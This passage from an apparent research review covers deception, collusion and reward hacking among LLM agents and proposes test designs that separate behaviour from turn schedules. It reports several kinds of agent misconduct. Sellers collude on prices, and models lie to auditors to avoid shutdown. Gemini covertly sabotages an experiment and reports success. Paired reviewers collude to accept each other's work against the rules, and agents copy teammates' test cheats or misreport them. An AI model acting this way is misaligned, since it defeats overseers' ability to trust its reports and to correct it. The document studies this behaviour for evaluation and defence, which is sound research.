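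Limiting the agents' information had a far larger effect. The index was 0.97 in the standard setup, 0.56 when the agents couldn't see the rival's price, 0.53 when they saw a summary of past results instead of the full record, and 0.31 with both changes. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the runs where only the rival's price was hidden ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Like the average price in Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations, the summary can obscure who cut prices and when.

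The agents' notes changed in the same way. Agents with full records and visible prices discussed the rival's behaviour in 96% to 99% of their notes, for example how it might respond to a price cut. Agents with summaries and hidden prices did so in only 3% to 6%.

Hiding prices isn't a reliable safeguard, though. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that could not, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The agent that could not see prices noticed from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and raised its price towards its rival's. Prices averaged 0.26, compared with a cost of 0.10 and the 0.36 that customers would pay at most. This was a single run, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

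### Sellers that can send messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) added conversation. Five agents sold metal to five others. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In one condition, sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The study ran 10 sessions with messages and 10 without, all with GPT-4.1 agents.

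The study describes its market as a continuous double auction, in which traders can make offers at any time and a trade takes place as soon as a buyer's offer meets a seller's. The simulation, however, ran in 30 rounds, and the program matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices at the end of each round. Sellers received one another's messages only in the next round, so a seller could not announce a price and see whether the others agreed before making its own offer.

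Even so, sellers with messages coordinated more, according to a language model that scored their private reasoning. They kept their asking prices above $90 on average and gradually moved them closer together. The effect on trade prices was less clear. These averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% intervals overlap ($88.06 to $92.87 and $86.18 to $89.69). Sellers with messages also earned less in total, $451 against $613, again with overlapping intervals. Higher asking prices probably reduced their sales, since dividing total profit by profit per lot gives an estimate of roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without.

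With the schedule held constant, pressure from the chief executive or an overseer changed prices more than the sellers' own messages did. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26. When the sellers were told that an overseer was reading their messages, the average price fell to $86.24.

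| Study | When sellers set prices | Timing varied |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Simultaneously, every period | No |
| Klein | In turn | No |
| Conjeaud and colleagues | On random clocks | From independent to simultaneous updates |
| Tadigotla | Simultaneously, every period or every third | Repricing interval and age of information |
| Fish and colleagues | Simultaneously, every period | No |
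| Keppo and colleagues | Simultaneously, every period | No |
| Bichler and colleagues | Simultaneously | Interval between decisions |
| Agrawal and colleagues | In rounds, with trades at the end | No |

None of the four studies of language-model sellers compares simultaneous with staggered moves, and Bichler and colleagues list asynchronous updates among the features of real markets that their experiments leave out. If language models behave like the Q-learning programs, staggering their moves should do little to stop collusion when they can see current prices, and more when they see only averages. But a language model may not need to learn punishment by trial and error, because its training data describes price wars and it can write down a plan to avoid one. It could therefore keep its price high while waiting for a rival to follow, which a Q-learning program without memory can't do.

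## Follow-up questions, repeated rounds and lasting agreements

Sellers can keep prices high because they meet again and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Agents that talk also respond to earlier events, and a test with a single exchange can't show how. Suppose the suspect in the hypothetical game falsely claims that it was at home at midnight, and the test ends there. The transcript shows the lie but not whether the suspect would repeat it, contradict it or confess if asked again. The suspect might also answer honestly for three days to win the village's trust and then lie on the fourth, in which case a test of any of the first three days would record only honest answers.

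### Asking again after a lie

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports how often GPT-5 stood by a lie when audited, in tests run before the model's release in August 2025. GPT-5 had to take measurements and report them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut its organization down. When the prompt said that nothing mattered except the model's goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 21% of runs and stood by it during the audit in 18% of all runs, or about six of every seven in which it lied. With a weaker statement of the goal, both figures were 3%. A version trained only to be helpful lied and persisted in 99% of runs with the stronger wording.

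Newer models may behave differently. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, in November 2025 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes denied its previous actions, while in March 2026 GPT-5.4 had low rates of covert deception. These short summaries don't report how often a model that has lied maintains the lie.

Maintaining a lie also takes skill. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told models to deceive consistently about trivia, translations and arithmetic. After a first false answer, the researchers gave the model an unrelated task and then asked a related question. OpenAI's o1 deceived again in 91% of cases, and 75% of those second answers were consistent with the first, or about 69% of cases overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B gave a false first answer more often than o1 did, but deceived again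 in only 7% to 8% of cases. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that these models struggled to remember the instruction while building on their earlier answer. If so, they answered truthfully the second time because they failed to keep up the lie, not because they were confessing. All of these models are old by current standards.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the model being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the run had no effect. Gemini then reported a successful run with no errors. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary left out any local changes, Gemini admitted what it had done. It later wrote that the questions "left me no room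 to lie by omission".

A test that ended with the report would have recorded successful concealment, but the agent confessed when questioned. This exchange comes from a single transcript. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs of the scenario, but the published rates don't show how often it confessed. Direct questions don't always get the truth. In *When Agents Collude*, the insider trader gave its manager a false answer when asked whether it had known about the merger.

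Questions can also prompt lies that an agent would not otherwise have told. In *Trilemma*, an agent that only had to say which task it wanted could keep its reason private without saying anything false, so the researchers had another agent chair the discussion and keep asking for reasons. Agents that avoided deception often withheld their reason at first and disclosed it when pressed, while others invented one. A test with more questions may therefore find more lies partly because it gives agents more occasions to lie.

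An experimenter can also ask about misconduct after the task is over. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may sincerely have thought the actions were allowed.

OpenAI tries to make admissions more reliable by removing the model's reason to hide things. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which the developers reward only for honesty. OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so we can't tell from it how much of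 the misbehaviour went unconfessed. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally.

A denial is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to say false things, and found little evidence that most of them believed otherwise. A model can come to believe what it was trained to say, or learn to say it by reflex. For their own tests, Cooney and colleagues trained models whose reasoning shows that they believe otherwise. One such model uses feminine French grammar for a user it believes is female, then denies knowing the user's gender. Without such evidence, an agent that repeats a false claim may be mistaken rather than lying.

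*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares models' belief in a claim with their willingness to defend it. When three models gave false answers on request, they rated the answers' probability of being true at 0.05 to 0.12 on average, but their commitment to defending them at 0.21 to 0.52. These are the models' own ratings, so they may not predict how the models would act under questioning.

### Fourteen linked tasks

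In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a much longer test. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who ran the debates about speaking order.) A performer agent works through 14 consulting tasks for a fictional start-up, from market research to a launch plan. Later tasks build on earlier ones, so a made-up figure in one report can cause problems in the next.

A supervisor agent, running GPT-5-mini, gives feedback on each attempt. It also updates three scores between −1 and 1, for its trust in the performer, satisfaction with the work and comfort in the collaboration. A task ends when satisfaction reaches 0.2 or after three attempts. The supervisor's memory holds the last seven exchanges word for word and summaries of older ones.

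Each task has a 50% chance of including an event that puts the performer under pressure, such as conflicting goals, competition, a moral dilemma, an order from a superior or missing information. Every event has four levels of pressure. In one example, the sales team wants to advertise impressive returns and the compliance team wants caveats. At the lowest level the teams disagree politely, while at the critical level their dispute threatens a $2 million pilot project.

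After the run, a separate auditor, running GPT-5, judges every attempt using the whole history. It looks for falsification, concealment and equivocation, as in the Among Us study, and has instructions to flag an attempt only if the performer plausibly meant to mislead for advantage. Unlike the supervisor's judgments, the auditor's can't affect what the performer does. On 155 attempts, the auditor's agreement with human experts was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

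Xu and colleagues ran each of 11 models 20 times, with the same sequence of events for every model.

| Performer | Attempts flagged as deceptive | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | −0.21 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | −0.75 |
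| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | −0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.3% | −0.90 |

The supervisor generally trusted deceptive models less, but it sometimes misjudged them. It trusted gpt-oss-120b about as much as DeepSeek V3.1, although the auditor flagged gpt-oss-120b more than twice as often. Most of the deception was falsification, whereas the Among Us agents mostly equivocated. The difference may come from the tasks, since a performer has to submit a report full of figures and can't just make a vague remark.

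Pressure seemed to increase deception, though Xu and colleagues tested this in only two models. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 20.7% at low pressure to 35.6%, 38.0% and then 47.8% at critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose from 45.8% to 64.7% at high pressure, then fell to 50.6% at critical pressure, where the model tended to remind itself to be honest. GPT-4o's standard errors were 7 to 15 percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance.

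Although the study covers a long series of tasks, it doesn't report a deception rate for each successive task, so it shows little about change over time. Models that needed more attempts to finish the tasks deceived more often (a correlation of 0.72), but this compares different models, and weaker models may both need more attempts and make more things up. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a given model becomes more deceptive as it goes on. In Shi's settlement, by contrast, the agents' fabrications did increase over ten rounds.

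The evidence for escalation consists of individual cases, which Xu and colleagues call a "chain of deception". In one, Qwen3-235B cited files from earlier tasks without saying where they came from, and the supervisor praised the work. On the next task, when the board demanded proof that the product was ready for large customers, the model attributed a figure of 33% to a file that didn't contain it. In another run, the supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the source of older documents. Two tasks later, Gemini wrote that it had "internalized the requirements", but it made the same mistake again. The statement was false, but Gemini may have written it as a routine reply to criticism, with no plan to deceive.

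A longer record did help the auditor. Xu and colleagues compared the full audit with one that judged only the step after each event, without the history. Across the four models compared, the deception rate was 7.1 percentage points higher on average in the full audit, and 12.6 points higher for GPT-4o. Some of the difference may come from which steps were judged, because the shorter audit apparently skipped all the others.

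The supervisor's trust scores could also reveal a performer that behaves well at first and exploits its reputation later. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores over each run, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### Agreements that outlast their reward

Two agents can also develop a shared habit over many rounds. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that check each other's work, using a game from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Each round, which Cahyono calls an episode, works as follows:

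1. Each agent tests a short program and records whether it contains a bug.
2. The agents exchange evidence in two rounds of messages, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow acceptance only if the agent has received the other's complete log, but the logs run to thousands of characters and never fit.
4. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other's work was actually correct. Accepting usually pays, although the rules require a rejection.
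5. Each agent writes a private reflection, which it keeps for later episodes.

Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. Some pairs openly agreed to do this. In one pair, a Gemini agent proposed accepting whenever the conclusions seemed reasonable, since neither agent could send a full log. More often, one agent privately relaxed the rule without an open agreement first. None of the GPT-6 Luna pairs made an explicit agreement, but they still accepted each other's work.

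Once a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved their history and continued from it under different conditions, so every condition started from the same 15 histories for each model. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted each other's work.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
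| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary for pairs to start colluding, because pairs that never received it never colluded. But most pairs kept colluding after they learned that the reward had ended.

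With the reward gone, replacing one agent stopped the joint acceptance. The newcomer always rejected, but its experienced partner still accepted in 73% of cases for GPT-6 Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Within five episodes, collusion formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. By contrast, pricing programs that learn by trial and error tend to stop colluding when they meet a new rival.

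The agents' memory sustained the collusion, but the part of memory responsible differed between models. Deleting past messages when the reward stopped ended collusion between GPT-6 Luna agents and reduced it to 45% for Gemini agents, but DeepSeek agents still colluded in every episode.

It is debatable whether this is collusion in the sense used here, which requires harm to a third party. The agents could not follow the rule without rejecting good work, and the evidence they exchanged was real. When Cahyono let them send complete logs and planted faulty work, the experienced agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they had learned to ignore an obstructive rule rather than to approve bad work. Cahyono considers it reasonable that the agents adopted the habit and sees the problem in its persistence. The persistence rates may be somewhat too high for agents in general, because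 the study left out pairs that hadn't colluded within ten episodes.

A test that resets memory every round would have missed nearly all of this. New agents began by rejecting, so each round would have shown two agents following the rule. Such a test would also miss it when an agent contradicts an account it gave in an earlier round, breaks a promise it made earlier, or tells a lie that relies on trust it has built up.

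### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also pick up misconduct from a record of what others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

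When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison overstates the effect of the teammate. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. When the record held no accepted cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, as did 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. A single accepted cheat raised Luna's rate to 96%, Terra's to 58% and GPT-4.1's to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

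A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test, and rejection reduced cheating less than one might expect. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still cheated, compared with 96% without that line.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the share of the others that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%. But all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. As in Cahyono's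 experiments, much of the effect depended on what the agent remembered.

The turn schedule may therefore affect an agent's behaviour by determining whose actions it has already seen. Suppose four agents submit work in a fixed order and each sees the earlier results. If the first cheats and the program accepts it, the other three are tested after seeing that cheating worked. A researcher who always put the same model last might conclude that it was especially dishonest. If all four submitted simultaneously, a cheat couldn't spread until the next round. Vaid didn't compare these schedules.

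The effect of a warning's timing is uncertain for a similar reason. After a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 20% cheated when there was no label. Vaid recommends warning a team before the system accepts a cheat, but the experiment varied the label, not the order in which agents read the warning and the acceptance.

Vaid measured whether agents cheated, but not whether they lied about it. An agent that breaks the rule can say so or conceal it in its report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives an example of misleading reporting in a similar task. Gemini 3.6 Flash planned to make a program return 100 as the factorial of 5, which is 120, to satisfy a faulty test. It then told the user that it had implemented the function to pass all the tests and had left the test file untouched. It is still unknown whether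 agents copy a teammate's misleading report as readily as its code.

### When more talk makes messages more informative

Extra rounds can also help a listener learn the truth. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that the listener can't verify. In a standard model, an expert knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a decision-maker chooses an action. The decision-maker wants the action to equal the number, while the expert wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they want.

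If the decision-maker believed exact reports, the expert would exaggerate. With a single message, the expert can credibly convey at most whether the number is below or above 0.3. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. The decision-maker's average loss is 0.0308.

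Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart (2003) showed in *Long Cheap Talk* that a longer conversation can make outcomes possible that a single message can't. In *The Art of Conversation*, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2004) applied the idea to experts. For the example above, it works like this:

1. The expert says whether the number is below or above 0.2. At the same moment, both sides name a random whole number from 1 to 9.
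2. If the expert said "below", the decision-maker chooses 0.1.
3. If the expert said "above", the sum of the two random numbers decides whether they keep talking, with a probability of 5/9.
4. If they keep talking, the expert says whether the number is below or above 0.4, and the decision-maker chooses 0.3 or 0.7. If they stop, the decision-maker chooses 0.6.

An expert whose number is exactly 0.2 wants an action of 0.3. If it says "below", it gets 0.1 and loses 0.2² = 0.04. If it says "above", it has a 5/9 chance of getting exactly what it wants and a 4/9 chance of getting 0.6, which means a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, so its average loss is again 0.04. With any lower number, the expert does better by telling the truth, because exaggerating risks an action that is far too high. Talk that carries no direct penalty therefore slightly reduces the decision-maker's average loss, to 0.0300, and reduces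 the expert's by the same amount.

The expert and the decision-maker have to name their random numbers simultaneously, as in Blum's coin toss. If the decision-maker went second, it would always choose a number that continued the conversation, because it wants more information. The expert would then face no risk and would exaggerate. An expert that went second could also choose the outcome it wanted. Having both sides commit to their numbers before revealing them would prevent this.

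The decision-maker also has to take part. If only the expert speaks, several messages are no better than one long one. The two sides' interests must also be fairly close. In this model, a single message conveys nothing once the expert wants an action more than 0.25 above the one the decision-maker prefers, and Krishna and Morgan's method raises that limit to about 0.35. Both sides must also understand what the messages mean and expect each other to follow the scheme. Another equilibrium always exists in which the decision-maker ignores everything the expert says.

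Adding rounds to a round-robin test doesn't meet the timing condition, because the agents still speak one after another. The two-agent games in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* have simultaneous messages, but the theory doesn't predict that language models will discover such a scheme without help. It also assumes that the only decision comes after all the talking. In LH-Deception and Cahyono's game, agents act and receive feedback after every exchange, so trust, habit and reward can change their behaviour in ways the theory leaves out.

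## Designing a test that separates the agent from the schedule

Shi and colleagues moved an agent from first to last place in the promise games and kept the rest of the schedule the same. Nobody seems to have done the same for whether an agent must speak, whether it chooses when to speak, or how much time it has during a conversation. In most comparisons so far, the task, the model or the wording changed along with the schedule, and any of these could have caused the difference in deception. A better experiment would run the same agents through the same task under several schedules.

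*Trilemma* shows that changing one thing at a time can be informative. In the main version, the agent chairing the discussion kept asking the others to explain why they wanted a task. In a second version, the chair had neutral instructions. Each version had 100 agents. Without the questions, the share of agents that made false claims fell from 30% to 13%, while the share that misled others using only true statements rose from 41% to 52%. About a quarter didn't deceive in either version. The pressure to explain therefore changed how agents deceived much more than how many of them did. Shi's promise games and settlement suggested something similar about the duty to speak.

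### One task under four schedules

Suppose four agents scout the land around a settlement, as in Shi's simulation. All run the same model, and each wants to end up with the most supplies, so each has a reason to hide what it finds. The experimenters decide in advance what every region contains in each of ten rounds. In each round the agents talk, then choose their actions without seeing one another's choices. Every scenario runs under four schedules:

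- **Round-robin.** Each agent must send one message per round, in an order that the program shuffles every round.
- **Optional turns.** The program calls on the agents in the same way, but they may pass.
- **Paused chat.** Agents choose when to post. The program stops the clock while they think, asks each of them whether it wants to post next, and picks at random if several do.
- **Live chat.** Agents choose when to post, and the clock keeps running while they think and write.

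The instructions differ only in the sentence that explains the schedule. The test includes a paused chat because moving directly from optional turns to a live chat would introduce both the choice of when to speak and time pressure at once.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Early and late positions within round-robin | Speaking order |
| Round-robin and optional turns | The duty to speak |
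| Optional turns and paused chat | The choice of moment |
| Paused chat and live chat | Time pressure, including messages that arrive while an agent is writing |

Random order matters for the first comparison because it gives every agent the same chance of speaking in each position. In the two chats, agents choose when to speak, so a late message may be a response to suspicion, as it may have been in Mittal's Werewolf games.

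Each observation covers one agent in one round, so every schedule gives 40 observations per game. If researchers instead counted every moment when an agent could have posted, the live chat would have far more opportunities than round-robin, and its rate per opportunity would be lower for that reason alone.

### When timing changes the conversation

The main confound is that a schedule also changes what the agents talk about. If one scout announces early that the east is safe, a second scout may only have to keep quiet about a drought there. If nobody has mentioned the east, the second scout may have to invent a story. The two schedules would then produce different numbers of lies even if the second scout would always make the same choice in the same conversation.

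To find out whether the freedom to stay silent makes an agent more willing to deceive, researchers have to hold the conversation constant, because changing the schedule also changes the conversation. Someone choosing a schedule for a real system may not mind that change, since it is part of the schedule's effect.

*Trilemma* tested whether an agent would use a movable appointment as an excuse to avoid a colleague's meeting. When all the agents started at roughly the same time, the agent had often made its decision before it knew about both the appointment and the meeting. It therefore didn't use the excuse, which could have been mistaken for honesty. The researchers fixed this by starting most of the agents a few minutes after the colleague's agent.

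Experimenters can replay fixed messages at different times. They write three scouts' messages in advance and test only the fourth scout. They can then deliver the same sentence about the east before the fourth scout starts writing, while it is writing or after it has posted. Any difference comes from when the sentence arrived. Scripted scouts can't respond to what the fourth one says, so the method works best for short exchanges.

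Branching preserves more of the interaction. The experimenters save a conversation just before a scout has to decide what to do about a drought, then continue from that point several times under each schedule. All the branches share the same past, as in Cahyono's experiments on lasting agreements. Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic, can already roll a conversation back and try something else. The saved conversations should come from all four schedules, because an agent that has spent five rounds in a round-robin may have developed habits that suit that schedule. It is also better to save many conversations and run only a few branches from each, because branches from the same point tend to resemble one another.

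Experimenters should also equalize message limits and thinking time. Without a limit, an agent in a chat might send five messages in a round, which gives it more chances to lie and to contradict itself. A limit of one message per round removes this difference, but it also makes the chat less like an ordinary one. Experimenters could run a second version without the limit to measure its effect.

To control thinking time, the test can apply the same cap on reasoning tokens everywhere. In the live chat, the program should calculate the delay from the number of tokens at a fixed speed, not from the server's actual response time.

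### A record that includes silence

An ordinary transcript shows messages in the order they appeared. To score withholding, researchers also need to know when each agent sent a message, when it reached each recipient and when the recipient's model processed it. They need a copy of the information each agent had at every step and a record of each chance to speak that it declined. The log must also distinguish a decision to pass from a crash or a lost connection, which look the same in a transcript.

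In the following invented example, scouts A and C are taking part in the live chat.

| Time | Event | What C knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The program shows C a drought in the east | The east is dangerous |
| 12 seconds | A posts that the east is safe and that it will go there | No change |
| 13 seconds | A's message reaches C's queue | No change, because C hasn't read it |
| 19 seconds | The program adds the message to C's context | A is mistaken about the east |
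| 20 seconds | C has a chance to post and declines | A is mistaken about the east |
| 60 seconds | A moves east | A has acted on the mistake |

At 20 seconds, C knew about the drought, had read A's mistake and chose not to correct it. If C had declined at 15 seconds instead, it would not yet have known that A was mistaken. A record of this kind makes it possible to calculate a withholding rate:

withholding rate = known false beliefs the agent left uncorrected / known false beliefs it had a chance to correct

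The measure counts each false belief once per round, however many chances the agent had to correct it. A belief also counts as uncorrected if the agent posts something irrelevant, so the measure works under round-robin too. Unlike the per-opportunity rate, the measure doesn't fall when an agent hides more by staying silent.

The experimenters can't tell from the record why C kept quiet, but they can investigate by branching the game at 19 seconds and changing C's goal. Suppose C warns A in 18 of 20 branches when they share a goal and in 5 of 20 when they compete. Then C evidently understood that the drought mattered, and competing made it less willing to say so. This comparison doesn't depend on C's account of its own reasoning, although that account can help.

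One run of *Trilemma* shows why motives matter. An agent running GLM-5.3 had strict instructions to protect its employee's confidences. It considered the reasons it might give for refusing a task, concluded that "there's no honest, non-revealing reason I can post", and sent no messages for the rest of the run. It withheld information to keep a confidence and avoid a lie, but in a transcript it would look just like an agent trying to mislead its colleagues.

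### Asking agents what they believe

Measuring the withholding rate requires knowing what the other agents believe. They don't always say, but researchers can ask them. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, Mirakhor (2026) asked agents for their beliefs in 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 models. In each meeting, every survivor speaks once in each of three stages, in a fixed order, and then they vote simultaneously. Just before the discussion and again just before the vote, each agent gives a probability that each other player is an impostor.

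The difference between the two answers measures how well an impostor deceived the crewmates:

deceptive efficacy = crewmates' average suspicion of the impostor before the meeting − their average suspicion after it

If crewmates put the probability that a player is the impostor at 0.30 before a meeting and 0.40 after it, the impostor scores −0.10. When each of the 21 models played against copies of itself, impostors left meetings under more suspicion on average than when they arrived, with average scores ranging from −0.167 to −0.005.

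They often won anyway. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, won 60% of its games as impostor, the highest share of any model, despite an efficacy of −0.023. Its opponents were copies of the same weak model, so its wins may be due more to poor detection than to skilled lying. The number of impostors also mattered a great deal. Against four crewmates, one impostor won 6.5% of games and two won 54.4%.

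Mirakhor then had different models play each other and rated them by their wins. Crewmates' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with their skill at identifying impostors. Impostors' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy, and of 0.47 with a score that combined kills and survival. Two other standard rating methods gave even lower correlations with efficacy. Mirakhor concludes that ratings based on wins miss impostors' deception entirely. A win rate is clearly a poor substitute for measuring deception directly, but "entirely" may be slightly too strong, because with 20 models a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.60.

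A negative efficacy doesn't prove that the impostors' lies failed. Suspicion may have risen because a witness spoke, and it might have risen further if the impostor had said nothing. To settle this, the experimenters could branch the meeting, replaying it with the impostor silent, and compare the crewmates' final beliefs in the two versions.

The games are also a poor measure of how often models choose to lie, because the program gives impostors three cover stories to choose from and rejects messages that would expose them as impostors. When this checking was turned on, the share of impostors' messages containing a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%.

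Mirakhor acknowledges that asking about beliefs only at the start and end of a meeting can't show which message changed them. In the scout experiment, the program could ask after every message. It should question copies of the agents, so that the agents in the game don't remember the questions or lose time answering them.

### How many games are enough

Suppose agents deceive in 28% of agent-rounds under one schedule and 20% under another. These inputs, like the others in this example, are illustrative. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If every observation were independent, the number needed per schedule would be

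n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much individual results vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. With p₁ = 0.28 and p₂ = 0.20:

n = 7.85 × (0.2016 + 0.1600) / 0.0064 ≈ 444

A single game provides 40 observations, so 12 games might seem to be enough. But observations from the same game are not independent. If one scout lies early on, the others may become suspicious, retaliate or repeat the lie. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation that lies between games instead of within them. With a value of 0.05, the required number of observations grows by a factor called the design effect:

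design effect = 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

The researchers therefore need 444 × 2.95 ≈ 1,310 observations per schedule. At 40 observations per game, that is 32.75 games, which rounds up to 33 per schedule and 132 across all four schedules.

The number of games required depends heavily on the intraclass correlation. If it were 0.20, each schedule would need 98 games, so a pilot study should estimate it first. Longer games reduce the requirement only slightly. Doubling the observations per game to 80 lowers it from 33 games per schedule to 28, and no game length could bring it below 23. Testing three pairs of schedules also creates three chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the requirement to 44 games per schedule.

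The example assumes researchers measure deception per opportunity. Measuring it per message would take more games if the agents sent few messages. Shi's competitive scouts sent about 17 messages per game, and at that rate each schedule would need about 48 games. Replaying the same scenarios under every schedule could reduce the number of games needed for either measure, because researchers could then compare matched games.

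### Software for running several schedules

*SAUCE* (Neuberger, Eckhaus and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that researchers could use for part of this test. A short configuration file specifies the agents, the topic and a "host" that decides who speaks next. Replacing the round-robin host with a random one changes the speaking order without changing the agents. Another setting lets agents decline a turn. The platform can also survey agents during a discussion without adding the questions to their history.

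The random host picks each speaker independently, so one agent might speak three times before another speaks once. The scout experiment would need a host that shuffles the order every round. SAUCE runs its optional turns, which it calls "asynchronous", by offering each agent frequent chances to speak, one after another. This is enough for optional turns and comes close to the paused chat. A live chat would need other software, because SAUCE can't interrupt an agent that is writing.

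Agents in SAUCE can decide whether to speak before writing a message, or write a message and then decide whether to post it. The second option, like Tanaka and colleagues' scored thoughts, leaves a record of what an agent held back. Writing the draft could affect the decision, so every schedule should use the same method.

In a demonstration by Neuberger and colleagues, four agents had ten minutes to agree on the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Two characters with reserved personalities stayed silent in most rounds, while an outspoken one repeatedly asked for their views. The demonstration didn't measure deception. In a test that does, such silence could come from the assigned personality rather than a wish to hide something, so all the scouts should have the same character description.

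Concordia, a framework for simulating groups of agents, supports a wider range of schedules. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes versions in which agents act simultaneously, in sequence or fully asynchronously. The sequence can be fixed in advance or left to a "game master", a program that runs the simulated world. A game master that is itself an agent would add a confound, because it might give more turns to agents that seemed suspicious.

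Current models could probably handle the live chat. Yakushev and colleagues found that models can react to new events in the middle of a task without special training.

### Does an orderly conversation look like a test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or play the role it thinks the experimenters want. Four colleagues who each speak exactly once per round, and never at the same time, could be a clue that the conversation is a test. No published experiment seems to have compared how often models suspect a test under different schedules, but there is some direct evidence about timing.

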